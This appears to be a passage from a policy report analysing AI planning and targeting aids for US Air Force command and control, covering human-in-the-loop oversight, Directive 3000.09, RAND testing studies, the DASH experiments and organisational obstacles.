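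The choice between keeping a person in the loop and on the loop matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator has time to examine only half of the 100 recommendations, and the unexamined half contains 45 sound ones and 5 bad ones. If the operator is in the loop and must approve each recommendation, none of the 50 goes ahead, so the force loses 45 good opportunities and avoids 5 mistakes. If the operator is on the loop and recommendations proceed unless stopped, all 50 go ahead. A commander might reasonably choose one arrangement for clearing airspace and the other for a strike.

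A person on the loop also needs a working connection to interrupt a drone or program, and in the air defense and drone missions the enemy would presumably try to cut it. The designers would have to decide beforehand whether a system that loses contact should stop or continue. That choice could matter more than how closely someone was watching before the connection was lost.

Other writers have faced the same difficulty. Marler and colleagues expected AI to recommend courses of action to human decisionmakers, but they also expected that the military might have to coordinate its operations at "greater-than-human speed," which is too fast for a person to approve every action. Posey and Stenzel wrote that people must never give algorithms total control, but they expected the balance between human and machine to vary with a decision's context and the level of authority it requires. CSIS went further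 and argued for moving people out of the most dangerous positions, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervisory role "on the loop."

The plan to give software more control based on its explanations therefore seems to use the wrong test. A better test would measure the software's error rate in conditions close to those of the mission and estimate how serious each error would be. Airspace clearance might pass fairly early, but recommending a strike on a launcher in a city might not pass even with excellent explanations.

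### What US policy requires

The main US policy on human judgment in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most recently updated it in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described that update as still pending in late July, so the 2023 version was still in force then, though its replacement may change the details.

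The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every strike, since the directive sets rules for weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where and for what purpose to use such a weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also requires testing. People must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a summary of the directive in the AI policy database AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

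The directive governs weapon systems, so a program that schedules tankers or routes evacuees is outside it, although the people who use the program still have to obey the law. The program that recommends plays against a launcher is harder to classify. If a commander approves each recommendation, the program does not select and engage targets by itself. If it sends orders directly to armed drones unless somebody interrupts, it arguably does. If the orders go to a human crew, a person still fires the weapon but may have less information about the target than the program has.

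CSIS wants the update to cover such software explicitly. It argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, even though the program that assigns the targets may be making the decision that matters. Just Security favors smaller changes and warns that people confuse the existing categories, including semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The CSIS proposal would close a gap, but a definition that includes any program whose output could contribute to a strike might also subject ordinary planning tools to rules meant for weapons.

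Congress may put part of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the "appropriate levels" requirement in the draft annual defense bill it finished on June 10, 2026. The draft also calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Enacting these provisions would make the principle harder for a future secretary to withdraw, but the department would still decide what "appropriate" means.

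On November 20, 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the quotation in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he referred to decisions made by "SI," apparently short for superintelligence, so he may not have meant ordinary military software. China's account said that the United States and China should keep AI "always under human control," as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in the written statements released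 after the talks.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. If it covers all military decisions that use AI, it reaches well beyond Directive 3000.09 and includes the planning aids that Lingel's team studied. But it requires very little of the people involved, since an operator who approves all 100 recommendations without reading them would still comply.

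## Testing the tools and putting them into service

Lingel and colleagues wanted testing to begin before anyone wrote the software. The Air Force would first play through a new kind of mission in wargames and tabletop exercises with the regional, space and cyber commands, and the other services would join later rounds. Headquarters staff would then rehearse their part in command-post exercises, which don't require aircraft in the air, before crews finally flew the mission.

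Each stage should change the requirements for the next. A tabletop exercise might show which data and tools the mission needs. Once programmers have supplied some of them, the players would return to the mission and revise the list. The software would go to the Shadow Operations Center, the experimental unit at Nellis, for workshops with operators. It would then go into command-post and flying exercises, where a test squadron would collect users' comments. The researchers compared this with Agile development, in which programmers release software in small steps and adjust their goals after hearing from users.

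The sequence should catch a badly conceived tool early, while it is still easy to change. It is less likely to catch a popular tool that gives bad advice. The public volume sets no acceptable error rate, so testers have no clear basis for failing a tool. The volume also does not include a test against deliberate deception, such as an exercise in which an opposing team plants decoys or false data to fool the software.

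If the Air Force set an acceptable error rate, it could also work out how much testing it needs. If a program solves 20 test problems without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the program must solve 299 problems in a row without a mistake. These figures apply only if the test problems resemble those of a war, and an enemy who understands the program will look for problems it gets wrong.

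### Measures for judging AI in command tasks

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a second RAND study, covered measurement in more depth. RAND conducted it for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Matthew Walsh and Eric Hastings co-wrote both this study and Lingel's report.

Researchers rated ten games and ten command tasks on ten sources of difficulty, including noise, missing information and the consequences of failure. A typical command task had nine of these difficulties, compared with two or three for a typical game. This supports Lingel's caution about AI's victories in games, since a program can master chess without handling most of the difficulties of air planning.

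The researchers then asked a panel of AI specialists which qualities in a program matter most for each difficulty. Based on the panel's ratings, 36 of the 80 pairings of a difficulty with a quality were critical. To score a program for a task, the researchers rated the task on each difficulty and the program on each quality from 0 to 4, multiplied the two ratings in each critical pairing and added up the products.

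The researchers tried this scoring method on two programs for writing the master air attack plan. One searches slowly for the best possible plan, while the other quickly builds a plan by taking the best-looking option at each step. The slow program scored 0 for computing efficiency and the fast one scored 4. Multiplying those scores by the task's tempo score of 2 added 0 to the slow program's total and 8 to the fast one's. The fast program scored higher overall, 199 to 176, because speed and ease of explanation counted for more than finding the best possible plan.

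For chess, the same method gave alpha-beta pruning, an older search technique, a score of 85 and AlphaZero a score of 33, although AlphaZero plays better. Walsh and colleagues say they designed the method for real-world uses, in which people need to understand and verify a program. That is fair, but it means that a high score is a reason to test a program and only a weak guide to how well it will perform.

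Lingel's team separated three kinds of test measure. Measures of performance describe the software, such as its run time and error rate. Measures of effectiveness describe what it does for the mission, and measures of suitability cover whether it keeps working in its real setting, with real users and under cyberattack. The team sorted 241 measures from 30 funding announcements by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It found a heavy emphasis on performance, so a program could do well on most of the measures and still be useless to a commander.

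Mission results can also be a misleading measure of a plan, because they depend partly on weather and luck. The researchers suggested using simulations to test whether a decision would have worked under other conditions. They also warned that a single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of mistakes a tool makes. Missing a missile launcher, for example, has very different consequences from reporting one that does not exist.

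One RAND case study comes close to a deception test. It compared two designs for recognizing targets from the air. One learned only by trial and error, and the other also took advice from a rule-based system. Only the second still worked well when the sensors were noisy. But noise is random, while an enemy builds a decoy to look like a real target, so a program could pass this test and still mistake a decoy for a target.

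Walsh's team did not supply the missing error rate. They argued that no standard set of effectiveness measures would suit every mission. That is reasonable, but it leaves the Air Force to choose a pass mark for each tool.

### Why a working tool may never reach its users

Software needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on a military network. Lingel and colleagues found that getting one was slow and difficult because many offices had to take part and few had any incentive to do so.

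Kessel Run, the Air Force's software team, got around this with a development platform that held a continuous authority to operate on secret networks. The approval covered the platform, which was built on technology from the company Pivotal, so new programs and updates built on it did not need separate approval. The platform became the easiest way to get any program into an operations center, and developers elsewhere came to depend on it.

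DARPA had funded a set of planning tools for the centers through its Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE) program. When Lingel's team wrote, these tools were "in limbo" because Kessel Run would have had to rewrite them for the Pivotal platform before anyone could field them. Kessel Run was busy with the daily "headaches" reported by operators, who had never fought the kind of war RSPACE was for. The rewritten tools would also have needed testing again, because new code can behave differently from the code it replaces.

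The delay does not show whether the RSPACE tools produced good plans, because an authority to operate concerns a program's security, not the quality of its advice. The researchers recommended giving continuous approval to more platforms. That would shorten the queue, but it would also give the Air Force more systems to defend.

Approval was only one reason that decades of research had yet to put an AI tool into the centers. An AI planner needs data from many of a center's 40-odd applications, and researchers take clean data for granted, but data quality varies widely in real operations. Kessel Run was also approved only up to the secret level, so even a rewritten tool would have had no direct access to top-secret intelligence. The Air Force had already tried to replace the whole system at once with an upgrade called AOC 10.2, but gave up after problems with cybersecurity and integrating outside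 software.

### The DASH experiments

Lingel's team did not have working software, but the Air Force has since run experiments with it. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, operators and software companies spend about two weeks together in Las Vegas building and testing tools.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the model behind these events. The model splits command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management, the direction of forces during an operation. These 13 include whether an object should become a target and which weapon suits it. The breakdown is much like the flow charts Lingel's team drew for its invented missions. DefenseScoop dates the first round to April 2025 but gives no performance figures for it.

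The second round took place in July 2025 at an unclassified site. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War, and the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and the department said that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

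That is impressive for two weeks' work, but a reviewer keeping up with 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 percent were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and at 90 percent, 600 would be. The software also has to rank the solutions well, because a commander needs a few good options for each problem rather than 300. The title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* refers to another weakness, the tendency of some AI systems to make things up.

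The task in the third round, in September 2025, was to generate whole courses of action. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026), a blog post, says that tools from six developers competed with American, Canadian and British planners. The problems included planning air strikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled Navy ship.

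Nellis Air Force Base published the main results. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's courses of action were viable and valid. The base also called the software "up to 90% faster," which slightly understates the difference between those times.

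If the figures are for single plans, people took about 40 minutes on average to produce a workable plan. A modern missile launcher typically needs only 5 to 30 minutes to fire and start moving. Software that takes one minute leaves most of that time for a person to check the plan, which is good evidence for Lingel's view that machines could ease the shortage of time in dynamic planning.

The comparison is weaker evidence that machines plan better than people, because it sets the best machine against typical human performance, and the best of several systems will look good partly by luck. The human score is also strangely low. Either trained planners produce unworkable plans about half the time when they are in a hurry, which would be alarming, or something about the problems or the scoring put them at a disadvantage. A fairer test would also report the average machine's score and use judges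 who did not know which plans came from people.

Testing one decision at a time can also miss how errors build up. Suppose software handled all 13 battle management decisions in sequence and got each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors were independent and nobody caught them, it would get all 13 right only 67 percent of the time.

Operators at DASH got the exposure to AI that Lingel's team found lacking in the centers, but the published scores cover the plans and do not measure calibrated trust. Col. Jonathan Zall, who developed the decision model, told DefenseScoop that he wanted AI services to work "behind the glass," mostly unnoticed by the operator. Operators may find it hard to learn which services to distrust if they rarely notice them. Zall also said that his team were not professional scientists and that he was not sure the model had transformed command and control yet.

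The DASH results also do not show how well the software would work if an enemy tried to deceive it or if data were stuck on separate classified networks. Another series, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, is held about every three months and comes closer to real conditions by using live data on operational networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that US Central Command could identify and act on ten times as many targets a day after adopting tools from one of these events.

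Officers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own experiments, told the auditors that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day and might reach 5,000 with advanced AI, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were the right ones.

### Four limits that better software would not remove

Lingel and colleagues named four obstacles that would remain even if the Air Force fixed its data and software. The first is authority over forces. Cyber Command and Strategic Command did not intend to hand control of their units to a regional commander, and the law may prevent it. They can agree to support that commander, who may still have no say over their priorities.

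Planning schedules also do not match. Air and ground staff may plan for the next day, while cyber forces can spend weeks or years getting into an enemy network. Space forces need hours or longer to change priorities. Software could fix the smaller clashes, such as a planning briefing that falls during the cyber center's shift change, but it can't fit years of cyber preparation into a 72-hour planning cycle.

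Regional differences make a common solution harder. A change that helps Cyber Command work with the Pacific operations center might make things worse for the center that covers the Middle East. Seven regional centers and six functional ones make 42 possible pairings, and the researchers expected that automated scheduling would need tuning for each combination.

The last limit is fragile communications. Spreading command over more sites makes it harder to destroy with one attack, but those sites then depend more on links that the enemy can jam or cut. The researchers were not sure that anyone had set requirements for tougher links or paid for them.

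These limits can make each other worse, as a parallel RAND study for the Air Force shows. In *Multiple Dilemmas* (2020), Priebe, Ligor and colleagues drew on more than 150 interviews and traced the extra approvals a cyber operation needs. They warned that missions relying on approval from outside the region are especially vulnerable when communications are under attack. A strike plan may be ready in a minute and still fail because nobody can reach the person who must approve its cyber part. Removing approvals would speed up operations, but Priebe and colleagues noted that it would also increase risk.

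Lingel's team said the limits had lasted because no single organization could remove them, the work would take longer than any one leader's time in office, and some of the organizations had little to gain. The team also cited honest disagreements about the trade-offs.

The GAO spoke to all 11 combatant commands for its April 2025 review and found much the same situation as the RAND team had more than five years earlier. Commands were still building largely separate systems for sharing data. Differences in budgets, authority and culture still hindered joint operations, and officials blamed some of the longest delays on moving data between classification levels. Leaders of the joint effort told the GAO that solving such problems was beyond their purview.

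GAO said less than Lingel's team about planning schedules and fragile links, and more about allies and contractors. For example, the United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on the same network unless those two countries also have an agreement with each other. Officials also worried about depending on a single company's AI software.

GAO mainly criticized the Pentagon for having no framework for guiding investment in joint command or measuring progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal year 2025. GAO recommended creating such a framework, sharing the lessons of experiments more widely and dealing with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, saying that a review process it was already developing would serve the same purpose. GAO accepted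 that the process could largely do so once it matured.

### What happened to the recommendations

Lingel's team gave the leading role to the Air Force Warfighting Integration Center, the office then in charge of developing the Air Force's joint all-domain command. The table lists the team's main recommendations and the closest later developments, though a resemblance between them does not prove that the Air Force was following the advice.

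| What the team advised | Air Force body | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Develop shared mission concepts in wargames and tell the other services about them | Warfighting Integration Center, with the Pacific and European air commands | Partly done. Officials on AFA's 2026 panel said they design the network around specific missions in future war scenarios. |
| Compare alternative command structures | Warfighting Integration Center, with Air Combat Command | GAO still described large operations centers as the Pentagon's usual approach in 2025. |
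| Put one body in charge of overseeing AI tools for command | The Air Force's acquisition office, with the Warfighting Integration Center setting priorities | Partly done. An office set up around 2022 integrates the command network, including its software. |
| Give continuous security approval to more software platforms | The Air Force generally | A Pentagon program announced in 2024 aims to bring in commercial software faster, but GAO describes it mainly as a way to buy and host software. |
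| Train command staff jointly in the capabilities of every domain | The Air Force, with the other services and the Joint Staff | Officials on AFA's panel praised joint exercises, which are useful but are not a common training program. |
| Develop missions, command structures, data and algorithms under one strategy | Warfighting Integration Center, reporting to the Air Force chief of staff | The Air Force has a chief architect for its network. GAO found no equivalent framework for the whole Pentagon. |
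| Set one data policy for all operations centers | Chief Data Office | GAO found in 2025 that combatant commands were still pursuing largely separate data-sharing efforts. |

Priebe and colleagues had described four options for the Air Force's command structure: making small changes to the present system, combining air, space and cyber forces under one commander, moving more of the planning to the regional commander's headquarters, and organizing forces by objective instead of by domain. They advised experimenting before any major change, because it was not yet clear how much any of these would help.

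The clearest progress is in oversight. C3BM, an office set up around 2022, has authority over the technical design of the Air Force and Space Force command network and manages about 50 programs. Its chief architect, Bryan Tipton, told AFA's panel that joint all-domain command as a whole was too vague a goal to measure progress against. His team instead breaks a future war into "mission threads," the steps that lead to a particular result. If a new fighter is due in a certain year, the team can schedule tests of whether planners will be ready to use it by then and whether it will receive good intelligence and targeting data.

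This is close to the method Lingel's team recommended, and it gives the Air Force a practical way to find out whether a tool helps with a mission. But C3BM has authority over only the Air Force and Space Force, so the Army and Navy would have to agree to adopt the same solutions. Tipton said his office works closely with both services and tries to get them to do so for important functions.
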